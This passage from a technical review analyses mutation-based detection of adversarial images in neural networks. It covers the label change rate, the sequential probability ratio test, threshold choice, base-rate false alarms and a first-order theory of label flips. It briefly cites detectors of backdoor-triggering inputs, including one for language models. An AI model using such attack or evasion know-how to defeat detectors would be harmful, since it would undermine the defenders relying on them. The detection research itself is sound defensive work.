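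The comparison with that detector doesn't show which would do better under the same conditions. All six of the detector's figures are identical to those Feinman and colleagues had published, so Wang and colleagues seem to have copied them rather than run the detector on their own networks. The original experiment used a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 82.6%, against 90.5% for GoogLeNet. It used the $L_0$ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes few pixels, while Wang and colleagues used the $L_2$ version. It also counted images with random noise as non-adversarial, which probably made the task harder. But Feinman and colleagues had the advantage of training their detector on examples of the same attacks, while the LCR needs no adversarial examples.

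JSMA and DeepFool were the easiest attacks to detect, with an AUROC above 0.93 for every operator on both datasets. Carlini-Wagner was the hardest on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, FGSM and the black-box attack were harder to detect. The best operator's AUROC was 0.896 for FGSM and 0.874 for the black-box attack, and Neuron Switch's was much lower. The black-box result may be less reliable because the substitute network for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy below 50%. Wang and colleagues considered that network too poor to use when they tested the full detector.

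Ranking the attacks by AUROC gives a different order from ranking them by average LCR. On MNIST, DeepFool images had a lower average LCR than FGSM images but a higher AUROC, probably because some FGSM images almost never change label. Those images are hard to tell from normal ones, however high the average LCR of the others.

Neuron Activation Inverse and Gaussian Fuzzing were the best operators, each coming first or tying for first in six of the twelve groups. When Gaussian Fuzzing led Neuron Activation Inverse, the margin was always below 0.005. Neuron Activation Inverse did better on the difficult groups, including the three hard attacks named above, and led by 0.037 on black-box images for CIFAR-10.

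### Whether the ranking of attacks holds up

Two papers from 2021 remeasured the LCR while comparing it with their own detectors. *Attack as Defense* (2021) used Wang and colleagues' networks and attacks, so it mainly checks whether their figures can be reproduced. In *GGT*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) used different networks, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG16 on SVHN (photographed house numbers). They ran the released code with at most 100 mutants and a mutation rate of 0.007, which they found worked best. The table shows the AUROC of the LCR in both papers.

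| Inputs | *Attack as Defense*, MNIST | *Attack as Defense*, CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, NAI | Chen and colleagues, SVHN, NAI | Chen and colleagues, SVHN, GF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.838 |
| DeepFool | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.966 | 0.835 |
| One-pixel | – | – | 0.998 | 0.950 | 0.823 |
| Local search | – | – | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.793 |
| Black-box | 0.968 | – | – | – | – |
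| FGSM | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.921 | 0.876 | 0.682 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.892 | 0.668 |
| Wrongly labelled | – | – | 0.924 | 0.890 | 0.726 |

JSMA and DeepFool were again easier to detect than FGSM and Carlini-Wagner in every column. Chen and colleagues let the one-pixel attack change three pixels so that it succeeded often enough, and it was also easy to detect. Local search was in between.

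The choice of operator mattered more than in the 2019 experiment. On SVHN, Gaussian Fuzzing scored far below Neuron Activation Inverse for every attack, and its 0.668 on Carlini-Wagner images is not much better than guessing. Wang and colleagues had recommended both operators. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune this one beyond its mutation rate, but that alone doesn't explain the difference between the operators, because both ran under the same conditions.

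The ranking may partly reflect how detectable the attacks are in general, rather than anything specific to mutants. The detector in *Attack as Defense* instead attacks the input again and counts the steps needed to change the label, on the theory that adversarial inputs need fewer steps than normal ones. With BIM as the second attack, it beat the LCR on all nine groups in the comparison, but on CIFAR-10, like the LCR, it did worst on FGSM (0.899) and Carlini-Wagner (0.918).

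The ranking also depends on the settings of each attack. In the first nMutant experiments, Carlini-Wagner images had the highest sensitivity of the four attacks on MNIST. In the 2019 comparison, nMutant had its lowest AUROC on that dataset against Carlini-Wagner. Average sensitivity and AUROC can rank attacks differently, as they do for FGSM, but this reversal suggests that the 2019 result applies only to one configuration of the attack on one network.

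The LCR is still a standard baseline. *NCCR* (2025), for example, used it as one of three in experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Attacks or ordinary mistakes

Unaltered images that the network misclassifies also have a high LCR. At a mutation rate of 0.05 on MNIST, misclassified images averaged 32.53%, above the 27.73% for Carlini-Wagner. At 0.007 on CIFAR-10, they averaged 39.76%, above both FGSM and the black-box attack. nMutant showed the same pattern on MNIST, where misclassified images changed label in 3.68% of copies and normal ones in 0.13%.

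Wang and colleagues count every mislabelled input as adversarial, so they don't see this as a flaw. But it means a high LCR is evidence of a doubtful label, and only indirectly evidence of an attacker. Suppose GoogLeNet processes 100,000 images like those in CIFAR-10, and 100 of them are adversarial. The network will also mislabel about 9,500 ordinary images. If the detector catches both kinds about equally often, 99% of the mislabelled images it flags will be ordinary mistakes. That is fine for a system that sends doubtful images to a person, but much less useful to a security team trying to detect attacks.

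Wu and colleagues tested the LCR only as a detector of ordinary mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.887 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (82.9% accurate on the same images), 0.931 for one trained on 50 ImageNet classes (98.1% accurate), and 0.901 for one trained on 100 ImageNet classes (90.9% accurate). These results support Wang and colleagues' observation that the LCR works better on more accurate networks. On separate test images from the 100 classes, the LCR flagged about 476 of the 556 mistakes, but also about 835 of the 4,444 correct labels.

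A second method did better on all three datasets, with AUROCs from 0.927 to 0.944. It measures conductance, which is how much each part of a network's last convolutional layer contributed to the winning score. It then passes the result to a small network trained to recognise mistakes. This takes 11 runs of the classifier and some extra computation, compared with 100 runs for the LCR. Combining the two methods raised the AUROC slightly, to between 0.933 and 0.957, so the LCR contains some information that conductance lacks.

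Neither Wu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared the LCR with the alternative that takes the least computation, flagging any input that the network labels with low confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made that comparison for a method closely related to nMutant. They altered each image in six mild ways, including a small rotation, blur and JPEG compression, and scored how stable the label and the confidence were. This consistency score was worse than confidence alone at detecting ordinary mistakes in every family of networks they tried. In one family, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times the computation. When the network was highly confident in its label, the share of altered copies that kept the label was barely better than chance at revealing mistakes.

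Attacked images gave the opposite result. Kalita and Singh used projected gradient descent, an iterative attack similar to BIM, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale. The consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. These results come from altering the inputs rather than the network, and mutants may behave differently. If the results carry over, the LCR is a computationally heavy way to find ordinary mistakes, and the better reason to use it is that an attack can make the network's own confidence misleading.

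## From disagreement to a verdict: the sequential test

A label change rate is a number between 0% and 100%, but a detector has to either flag an input or let it through. It therefore needs a threshold and a rule for how many mutants to run before deciding which side of the threshold an input is on. Wang and colleagues set the threshold using only normal inputs. To decide when to stop running mutants, they use the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which takes observations one at a time and ends once the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the test in the 1940s for quality control in factories.

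### A threshold that needs no examples of attacks

The threshold is

$$\varsigma_h = \rho \cdot \varsigma_{nr}$$

where $\varsigma_{nr}$ is the upper end of the 99% confidence interval for the average LCR of normal inputs, and $\rho$ is a factor of at least 1 that the user chooses. On MNIST, with Neuron Activation Inverse at a mutation rate of 0.05, normal images had an average LCR of 3.88%, plus or minus 0.53 percentage points. The upper bound is therefore 4.41%, which is also the threshold if $\rho = 1$. On CIFAR-10, with a mutation rate of 0.005, the same calculation gives 5.96%.

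This calculation uses no attacked images. In the nMutant paper, Wang and colleagues prefer this approach because the average for normal inputs is fairly stable for a given network and can be measured in advance with test data. The average for attacked inputs varies from attack to attack, and nobody knows it for an attack that doesn't exist yet. On MNIST, a threshold halfway between the averages for normal and JSMA images, at about 31%, would work well against JSMA but miss many Carlini-Wagner images, whose average is 27.7%.

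The threshold has to be measured again for every network, operator and mutation rate. Some related methods avoid a fixed threshold. *BDMMT* (2023) detects text that triggers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a language model. It trains a separate network to recognise how predictions change across mutants, which requires backdoor examples. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* only ranks adversarial inputs by the share of mutants that disagree, so that testers can run the most promising ones first. A detector at run time can't rely on a ranking because it has to judge each input as it arrives.

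### The two hypotheses and the ratio

The test chooses between two hypotheses about an input $x$:

$$H_0: \mathrm{LCR}(x) > \varsigma_h \qquad\qquad H_1: \mathrm{LCR}(x) \le \varsigma_h$$

The detector flags the input as adversarial if it accepts $H_0$ and passes it as normal if it accepts $H_1$. The LCR here is the rate over all mutants the operator could produce, and the detector can only estimate it from a sample.

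No reasonable number of mutants could separate an LCR just above the threshold from one just below it. The test therefore has an indifference region, which extends a distance $\delta$ on either side of the threshold and in which either verdict is acceptable. Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to a tenth of $\varsigma_{nr}$. After $n$ mutants, $z$ of which changed the label, the detector computes

$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z}$$

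where $p_1 = \varsigma_h - \delta$ is the lower edge of the indifference region and $p_0 = \varsigma_h + \delta$ is the upper edge. $R$ is the probability of these results if the LCR were at the lower edge, divided by their probability if it were at the upper edge. A small ratio therefore points to a high LCR. The detector flags the input once the ratio falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, passes it once the ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, and otherwise runs another mutant. The parameter $\alpha$ limits the chance of passing an input whose LCR is above the region, and $\beta$ limits the chance of flagging one whose LCR is below it. Wang and colleagues set both to 0.05.

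Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, reversed the test to find images that trigger a backdoor, whose labels change less often under mutation than those of normal images. They raised the mutation rate until most normal images changed label, swapped the hypotheses and flagged the images with a low label change rate (LCR).

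### A worked example

With a threshold of 4.41%, $\delta$ is 0.441 percentage points, so $p_1$ is 3.969% and $p_0$ is 4.851%. The logarithm of the ratio is easier to work with because each mutant adds a fixed amount to it. A label change adds $\ln(0.03969/0.04851) = -0.2007$, and an agreement adds $\ln(0.96031/0.95149) = +0.0092$. The log ratio starts at 0. The detector flags the input if the log ratio falls to $\ln(0.05/0.95) = -2.944$ and passes it if the log ratio rises to $+2.944$.

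One label change counts for as much as nearly 22 agreements. Changes are rare when the LCR is near 4%, so each one is informative, while agreements are expected almost every time under either hypothesis and so provide little evidence. The table shows roughly how long the test takes for different inputs.

| LCR of the input | Average step per mutant | Verdict | Mutants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.5% (average for FGSM) | −0.105 | Flagged | 28 |
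| 27.7% (average for Carlini-Wagner) | −0.049 | Flagged | 60 |
| 10% | −0.012 | Flagged | 250 |
| 0% | +0.0092 | Passed | 320 |

The number of mutants needed rises steeply as the LCR approaches the threshold. This probably explains why adversarial inputs on MNIST took 74.1 mutants on average, even though most attacks had an average LCR of about 50% or more. A few inputs with low LCRs take hundreds of mutants each and pull the average up.

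An input exactly at the threshold would take about 4,700 mutants on average. A test with a fixed sample size would need about 5,850 for every input to distinguish 3.97% from 4.85% with the same error bounds. The sequential test avoids most of that work because few inputs are that close to the threshold.

The figure of 320 assumes that the detector checks the ratio after every mutant. In Wang and colleagues' pseudo-code, the check comes only after a label change, so an input whose label never changes would never get a verdict. In the text, they describe making a decision after every update, which is the sensible way to implement it.

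### At least 15 label changes, and the effect of a cap

When $\delta$ is a tenth of the threshold, each label change adds $\ln(0.9/1.1) = -0.2007$ to the log ratio, whatever the threshold is. Reaching −2.944 would take 14.7 label changes, so the detector needs at least 15 to flag an input. Chen and colleagues define $\delta$ this way, so their minimum is always 15. Wang and colleagues base $\delta$ on the bound for normal inputs, which gives the same value only when $\rho = 1$. Their minimum rises to 23 at $\rho = 1.5$, 30 at $\rho = 2$ and 45 at $\rho = 3$.

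Agreements push the log ratio the other way, so a longer run needs more label changes. For the worked threshold, the condition for flagging an input simplifies to

$$z \ge 14.03 + 0.044\,n$$

The detector flags an input as adversarial once it has about 14 more label changes than an LCR at the threshold would produce, and passes it once it has about 14 fewer.

A tight cap on the number of mutants can make the detector miss inputs that the LCR separates easily from normal ones. With a cap of 100, an input that uses all of them needs 19 label changes to be flagged. Carlini-Wagner images with an average LCR would nearly always reach that number, but an image with an LCR of 10% would almost never reach it. With a cap of 20, an input that uses all of them needs 15 changes. Even an image with an LCR of 54.5%, more than ten times the threshold, would reach 15 only about 5% of the time.

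A cap of 100 mutants also prevents the detector from formally passing any input. At this threshold it needs at least 320 mutants to pass an input, so every input that it doesn't flag is undecided. Chen and colleagues used that cap in their comparison, and their pseudo-code gives no verdict when the mutants run out. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020), which describes a similar test that alters the image instead of the network, declares an undecided image non-adversarial. This is a natural default, but "passed" then covers both inputs with strong evidence of a low LCR and inputs for which the test ended without enough evidence to decide.

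Wang and colleagues had 500 mutants for each setting. An input with between 8 and 36 label changes can still be undecided after all 500, and the average normal MNIST image, with about 19, is in that range. They don't explain how they counted undecided inputs, but they define accuracy on normal inputs as one minus the false alarm rate, which suggests that they counted them as passed.

A cap affects AUROC much less, because AUROC is calculated from the LCR, not the verdict. Jin and colleagues used 100 mutants made with a form of Gaussian Fuzzing and measured an AUROC of 0.976 for Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST. Their detector took 230 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the classifier alone.

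### Accuracy in the 2019 experiment

The table shows Wang and colleagues' results with $\rho = 1$. "Caught" is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, averaged over all the attacks and the wrongly labelled images, and "passed" is the share of normal images that the detector let through. The CIFAR-10 averages don't include the black-box attack.

| Operator | MNIST: caught | MNIST: passed | MNIST: mutants | CIFAR-10: caught | CIFAR-10: passed | CIFAR-10: mutants |
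|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Activation Inverse | 96.4% | 89.7% | 74.1 | 90.6% | 74.0% | 86.1 |
| Gaussian Fuzzing | 94.9% | 90.8% | 75.5 | 85.5% | 79.3% | 121.7 |
| Weight Shuffling | 91.4% | 92.9% | 105.4 | 74.8% | 81.6% | 176.2 |
| Neuron Switch | 83.9% | 94.7% | 145.3 | 56.6% | 84.6% | 303 |

The mutant counts are averages for adversarial inputs. Normal inputs usually need more mutants because each agreement moves the ratio only slightly. The counts for Neuron Activation Inverse are somewhat higher than the figure of about 69 that Wang and colleagues used to estimate how much computation detection takes. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

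Neuron Activation Inverse caught the most adversarial inputs on both datasets, but it also raised the most false alarms, 10.3% on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. Ranking the operators by accuracy on normal images exactly reverses their order on adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, switching from Gaussian Fuzzing to Neuron Activation Inverse raises the detection rate by 5.1 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 5.3. Part of its lead therefore comes from a threshold that flags inputs more readily. The two operators' AUROCs, which don't depend on the threshold, are much closer.

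The Neuron Switch result for CIFAR-10 can't be right as described. Wang and colleagues say they used a mutation rate of 0.005, at which the adversarial groups had an average LCR of about 0.46%. The test flags an input only if at least 15 of 500 mutants change its label, which is an LCR of 3%. With an average of 0.46%, at most about 15% of the inputs could be flagged, but the table lists 56.6%. A likely explanation is that they used a mutation rate of 0.007 for this operator, which gives much higher LCRs.

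### Raising the threshold

Wang and colleagues also tried $\rho$ at 1.5 and 2 on MNIST and at 2 and 3 on CIFAR-10. As $\rho$ rose, the detector passed more normal images, caught fewer adversarial ones and needed more mutants. Because the indifference region's $\delta$ is fixed, raising the threshold brings $p_0$ and $p_1$ closer in relative terms. Each label change is then weaker evidence, so the test needs more mutants.

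The nMutant experiments, which used the same kind of test with a factor $\mu$ in place of $\rho$, show that the size of the trade-off can depend on the attack. Raising the threshold by increasing $\mu$ from 1.2 to 2 on MNIST increased the share of normal images passed from 96.4% to 98%. The share of Carlini-Wagner images caught fell only from 96.9% to 94.7%, but the share of FGSM images caught fell from 81% to 62.4%.

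In those experiments, a higher factor $\mu$ reduced the number of mutations needed because it widened nMutant's indifference region. The exact figures warrant some caution. With the stated settings and $\mu = 1.2$, the test should require at least nine label changes to flag an image, but the reported average for JSMA images was 3.6.

Wang and colleagues recommend a small $\rho$ for applications with high safety requirements. This makes sense if a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm and the system can tolerate rejecting or rechecking many good inputs, which on CIFAR-10 would be about a quarter of them.

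### Why 5% error bounds allow 26% false alarms

An error bound of 0.05 seems to promise that the detector will wrongly flag at most 5% of normal inputs. Chen and colleagues describe the bounds in roughly this way, with $\alpha$ as the probability of flagging a normal input and $\beta$ as the probability of missing an adversarial one. But the bounds are about whether an input's LCR is above the threshold, which isn't the same as whether the input is adversarial. (Chen and colleagues also have the two the wrong way round, though this makes no difference when both are 0.05.)

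If a normal image has an LCR of 12%, the test will almost certainly conclude, correctly, that its LCR is above 4.41%. The detector then flags the image, which is a false alarm even though the test made no error. Similarly, if an adversarial image has an LCR of 1%, the test can correctly conclude that its LCR is below 4.41%, and the detector then misses the attack.

Many normal images have an LCR above the threshold because the threshold is an upper bound on their average LCR, not on each image's LCR. If Wang and colleagues computed the confidence interval in the usual way, the LCRs of normal images have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. The threshold is only about half a point or one point above the average, so it would probably flag nearly half of normal images if their LCRs were spread evenly around the average. The observed shares were 10%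 and 26%, which suggests that most normal images have LCRs close to zero and a minority have high ones.

Measuring more normal images would make this slightly worse. With 100,000 images instead of 1,000, the confidence interval would shrink to about a tenth of its width and the MNIST threshold would fall from 4.41% to about 3.93%. Lowering $\alpha$ and $\beta$ wouldn't help much either. With both at 0.01, the detector would need at least 23 label changes to flag an image and about 500 consecutive agreements to pass one, but it would still flag normal images whose true rates are high.

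A better approach is to choose an acceptable false alarm rate and derive the threshold from it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Attack as Detection* for a detector of backdoored images. They sort the scores of $N$ normal images and, for an acceptable rate $r$, use the score in position $r \times N$ from the top as the threshold. For the LCR, a 5% rate and 1,000 normal images would mean using the 50th-highest LCR. This still needs no examples of attacks. The false alarm rate on new inputs may be different. *PASA* (2024) warns of this for its own thresholds, which it sets for rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on validation data. But the user would at least be controlling the right quantity. The sequential test could stay the same except for a higher threshold.

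Zhao and colleagues also show that fewer false alarms are possible on the same two networks. Their detector, like the one in *Attack as Defense*, measures how hard it is to attack each image again. A version that combines several such attacks had a false alarm rate of 1.9% on MNIST and 7.6% on CIFAR-10. It caught at least 99% of the images from every attack on MNIST and 83% to 99% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. But Zhao and colleagues trained it on examples of the attacks they tested it against, which gave it an advantage.

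### When one input in a thousand is an attack

When attacks are this rare, false alarms far outnumber real ones even at a 5% false alarm rate, and the measured rates are higher. The table applies the results for Neuron Activation Inverse to 100 attacks and 99,900 ordinary images like those in the two test sets. It assumes that the detector flags wrongly labelled images at its average detection rate for adversarial inputs.

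| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged, out of 100 | 96 | 91 |
| Wrongly labelled images flagged | 1,640 | 8,600 |
| Normal images flagged | 10,110 | 23,510 |
| Share of alarms that are attacks | 0.8% | 0.3% |

On CIFAR-10 the detector would flag nearly a third of all inputs, and someone would have to check about 350 alarms for each attack. Counting wrongly labelled images as successes, as Wang and colleagues do, raises the share of useful alarms to 15% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10.

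Security researchers have long known about this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Early detectors based on data mining failed because they could not get their false alarm rate below about one in a thousand. The limit is similar in the example above. For half of the alarms to be attacks, the detector could flag only about 100 of the 99,900 inputs that were not attacks, or 0.1%.

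Raising the threshold enough to reach 0.1% would make the detector miss more attacks. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same trade-off in a system that looks for malicious commands on computers. The system produced far more false positives than its developers expected, enough to make the real attacks hard to find, and they warn that adjusting the models to remove false positives risks letting more malicious commands through.

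## Why a small change to the weights flips a label

Wang and colleagues explain the high LCRs of adversarial inputs by where these inputs lie. An attack that looks for the smallest successful alteration stops just after it crosses the decision boundary. A mutant's boundary is in a slightly different place, so the input often ends up back on the correct side. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Attacks look for the smallest alteration that changes the label.
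2. Most adversarial inputs therefore lie just past the decision boundary, closer to it than most normal inputs.
3. A mutation moves the boundary a short way, in a direction that varies from mutant to mutant.
4. When the boundary moves, inputs close to it are more likely to change sides than inputs further away.

If all four hold, adversarial inputs will have higher LCRs than normal ones. Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. Their experiments measured how often labels changed but not how far the inputs were from the boundary, so the high LCRs fit the argument but could have another cause.

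DeepFool shows how the argument is supposed to work. It moves an image only about 2% further than needed to cross the boundary, so an image that starts at a distance $d$ from the boundary ends up about $0.02d$ past it, or one-fiftieth of its original distance. This ratio is the same however small $d$ is.

The near-boundary argument doesn't apply to every attack. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, make it only for attacks that keep the $L_2$ change small. They expect attacks that limit the $L_\infty$ change, such as FGSM, to end up far from the boundary.

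The measured LCRs don't follow this division. On MNIST, with Neuron Activation Inverse at the highest mutation rate, FGSM images changed label about twice as often as Carlini-Wagner images, although only the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the alteration. So whether a label flips depends on how much the input's scores shift when the weights change, as well as on how near the input is to the boundary.

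### A first-order estimate of the flip probability

Both factors appear in a simple estimate of how often a mutant changes an input's label. Let $g$ be the input's margin under the original weights $\theta$, and let a mutation add a small change $\delta$ to those weights. The new margin is approximately

$$g(\theta + \delta) \approx g(\theta) + \nabla_\theta g \cdot \delta$$

Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_\theta g$ is the rate at which the margin changes as one weight changes. Using these rates to predict the effect of a small weight change is a first-order approximation, because it treats the margin as a linear function of the weights.

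Suppose the mutation adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mutant's margin then follows a bell curve centred on $g$, with standard deviation $\sigma \lVert \nabla_\theta g \rVert$. The label flips when the margin falls below zero, which has probability

$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi(-r), \qquad r = \frac{g}{\sigma \lVert \nabla_\theta g \rVert}$$

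where $\Phi(-r)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies more than $r$ standard deviations below its centre.

*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) gives a formula of the same form for a network that adds Gaussian noise just before its last layer. That formula is exact because only a linear step follows the noise. *VerIDeep* (2018) uses the same kind of expansion to find inputs whose outputs would reveal tampering with a network, and concludes that the size of the gradient measures an input's sensitivity to the weights.

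| $r$ | Chance of a flip | Expected label changes in 500 mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 250 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 154 |
| 1 | 16% | 79 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 11 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.7 |

Flips quickly become rare as $r$ grows. Raising $r$ from 1 to 2 makes them 7 times rarer, and raising it from 2 to 3 makes them another 17 times rarer.

### More mutants or larger mutations

Wang and colleagues' method gives a threshold of 4.41% for MNIST, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 1.7. In this model, the detector flags inputs with a lower $r$ and passes those with a higher $r$, apart from sampling error.

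Using more mutants doesn't help detect an adversarial input whose $r$ is 3, because its label changes on only about 0.13% of mutants, far below the threshold. With 500 mutants, there is about an even chance that its label never changes. With 50,000, its label would change about 67 times, which would measure the rate precisely but not raise it.

Larger mutations raise the flip rate. Doubling $\sigma$ halves $r$ from 3 to 1.5 and increases the chance of a flip from 0.13% to 6.7%, which is above the threshold. But it does the same for any normal input with an $r$ of 3, so the threshold has to go up too. Changing $\sigma$ can't change which of two inputs is more likely to flip, because it divides both values of $r$ by the same number. Within this model, larger mutations help only by making rare flips common enough to count.

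The 2019 results allow a rough check. On MNIST, Neuron Activation Inverse changes 3 neurons at a mutation rate of 0.01 and 12 at 0.05. If the effects of different neurons add up like independent noise, four times as many neurons should double $\sigma$. Carlini-Wagner images had an average LCR of 12.07% at the lower rate, which corresponds to an $r$ of 1.17. Doubling $\sigma$ halves $r$, which gives a predicted LCR of 27.9% at the higher rate. The measured average was 27.73%. For wrongly labelled images, the predicted LCR is 29.9% and the measured LCR was 32.53%.

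That agreement is partly luck. The same calculation predicts 13% for normal MNIST images, but the measured average was only 3.88%. For Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at the highest mutation rate, it predicts 29%, but the measured average was 41%. One problem is that the calculation assumes that all inputs in a group have the same $r$. Doubling $\sigma$ probably makes no visible difference to the many normal images that almost never change label.

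The value of 1.17 is surprising because an attack that stops at the boundary should produce inputs with a margin near zero, and so an $r$ near 0 and an LCR near 50%. Either the Carlini-Wagner images were further past the boundary than the design of the attack suggests, or the mutations tended to preserve their wrong labels. Researchers can't tell which from LCRs alone, so they need to measure the distances directly.

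### Where the estimate breaks down

None of the four operators in the 2019 detector adds a little noise to every weight. Neuron Activation Inverse, for example, reverses the sign of some weights, which changes each of them by twice its magnitude.

The toy layer used earlier to explain the operators shows how badly a straight-line approximation can handle that. When the operator reverses neuron A's weights, the approximation predicts an output of −3, but the ReLU function makes the actual output 0. For neuron B, tiny changes to the weights have no effect, so the approximation predicts that the output will stay at 0, but it rises to 3.

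If a mutation changes many neurons, their combined effect on the margin may still look roughly like a bell curve. That is more plausible for a GoogLeNet mutant with 56 inverted neurons than for a LeNet mutant with 3.

The estimate also covers only one rival class, while a ten-class network has nine. If two rivals each have an $r$ of 1, the chance of a flip is between 16% and 29%, depending on how closely their scores move together. An input with three classes tied for the highest score could change label in two-thirds of mutants.

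With a single rival, the chance of a flip can't exceed 50%. Yet JSMA images on MNIST had an average LCR of 62% with Gaussian Fuzzing at a mutation rate of 0.05. Some of these images may have had several close rivals. Mutations may also lower the wrong class's score more often than they raise it, which would make sense if the attack depends on a precise combination of weights that almost any change disrupts. The input could then be fragile without being especially close to the boundary.

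### Three distances to the boundary

"Distance to the boundary" can refer to three quantities:

- the smallest alteration of the input that changes its label
- the margin, or the confidence that goes with it
- the smallest change to the weights that changes the label

The names vary between papers. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), for example, uses "margin" for the distance in input space and "logit margin" for the difference between scores.

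Attacks such as DeepFool minimise the change to the input, but a mutant changes the weights. The near-boundary argument therefore holds only if inputs whose label flips after a small change to the input also flip after a small change to the weights.

This can fail even in a classifier with two weights. Suppose its score is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, both weights are 1, and the label depends on the sign of the score. With two classes and one score, the margin is the size of the score. The last column gives the chance of a flip when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

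| Input | Margin | Smallest change to the input | Smallest change to the weights | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 2.3% |
| B = (10, −8) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.16 | 38% |

B is twice as far from the boundary as A by the first two measures, but its label flips about 16 times as often. B's score is a small difference between two large contributions, 10 and −8, so a small change in either weight can change its sign. The flip probabilities are exact because the score is a linear function of the weights.

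In a linear classifier like this one, the score changes at the same rate everywhere, so an input with a larger margin is always farther from the boundary in input space. In a deep network the rate varies, so an input with four times A's margin could still be closer to the boundary than A.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, measured how well an image's margin agrees with its distance to the boundary in adversarially trained networks. They estimated the distance for 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In most of the networks, images with larger margins tended to be further from the boundary, with a correlation of up to 0.86. In two of the networks, the correlation was much weaker.

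Wang and colleagues' networks had no adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues caution that an image's distance from the boundary may mean little in fragile networks, where every image is close to it. The near-boundary argument can still hold, because it only requires adversarial inputs to be closer than normal ones, but the agreement found in robust networks may not hold in fragile ones.

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, studied how distance relates to changes in the weights. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different, desired result, such as a rejected loan application changed just enough to be approved. Finding the closest one is the same mathematical problem as finding a minimal adversarial example. They retrained networks from a different random starting point, or with one training example left out, and found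 that in the worst case 94% of the counterfactuals no longer got the desired result.

That fits the idea that inputs just past a boundary are fragile, but moving counterfactuals further from the original input did not reliably make them stable. In most of Black and colleagues' comparisons, this distance explained only about 5% of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed. A deep network has many boundaries, so moving away from one can bring an input closer to another. They also illustrate that two points equally far from a boundary can differ in how stable their labels are. High confidence combined with scores that change slowly around the input was a better guide to stability than distance.

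The warning about distance still applies to mutants, but the failure rates don't, because retraining can change a network much more than a mutation that passes the 90% accuracy filter can.

### The smallest weight change that flips a label

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) derive a formula for the third kind of distance. The formula is exact if only one layer changes and the later layers are locally invertible, meaning the change needed in the final scores can be traced back to that layer.

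The last layer is the easiest case. Let $z$ be the list of numbers that enters it. The most efficient way to remove a margin of $g$ is to lower the winning class's weights and raise the runner-up's by equal amounts, both in the direction of $z$. The total change has size

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert = \frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\, \lVert z \rVert}$$

The gradient of the margin with respect to these weights has size $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert z \rVert$, so dividing the smallest weight change that flips the label by $\sigma$ gives exactly the $r$ in the flip probability. With more layers, the same relation holds to first order. In this model, the LCR measures an input's distance from the boundary in weight space, in units of the mutation size.

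Suppose the margin is 3 and $z$ has length 10. The smallest weight change that removes the margin has size 0.21. If a mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight in the last layer, $r$ is 2.1 and the label flips in about 1.7% of mutants. In LeNet, this layer has 840 weights, not counting biases, so the noise has a typical total size of 2.9. This is nearly 14 times the smallest sufficient change, but it seldom flips the label because most of the noise is in directions that don't affect this margin.

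Evans and Tanner tested their formula on a small five-layer network that sorts points on a plane into four classes. For one input, they predicted that flipping the label would take a change of at least 0.421 in the first layer or 0.104 in the fourth. They then trained one layer at a time to flip the label, with a penalty that kept the change small. Every change that worked was larger than the predicted minimum, the closest by about 6%.

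The location of a mutation can therefore matter as much as its size. In this network, the first layer needed four times as much change as the fourth. The pattern was different in a ten-layer linear network, where the change required was largest in the first layer, dropped sharply in the second, rose gradually with depth and fell again in the last. An operator that picks neurons at random doesn't adjust for these differences, so its mutants can vary a lot in how much they affect the same input.

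For changes spread over several layers there is no exact formula, but there is a lower limit. Any change $\Delta\theta$ that flips the label must satisfy

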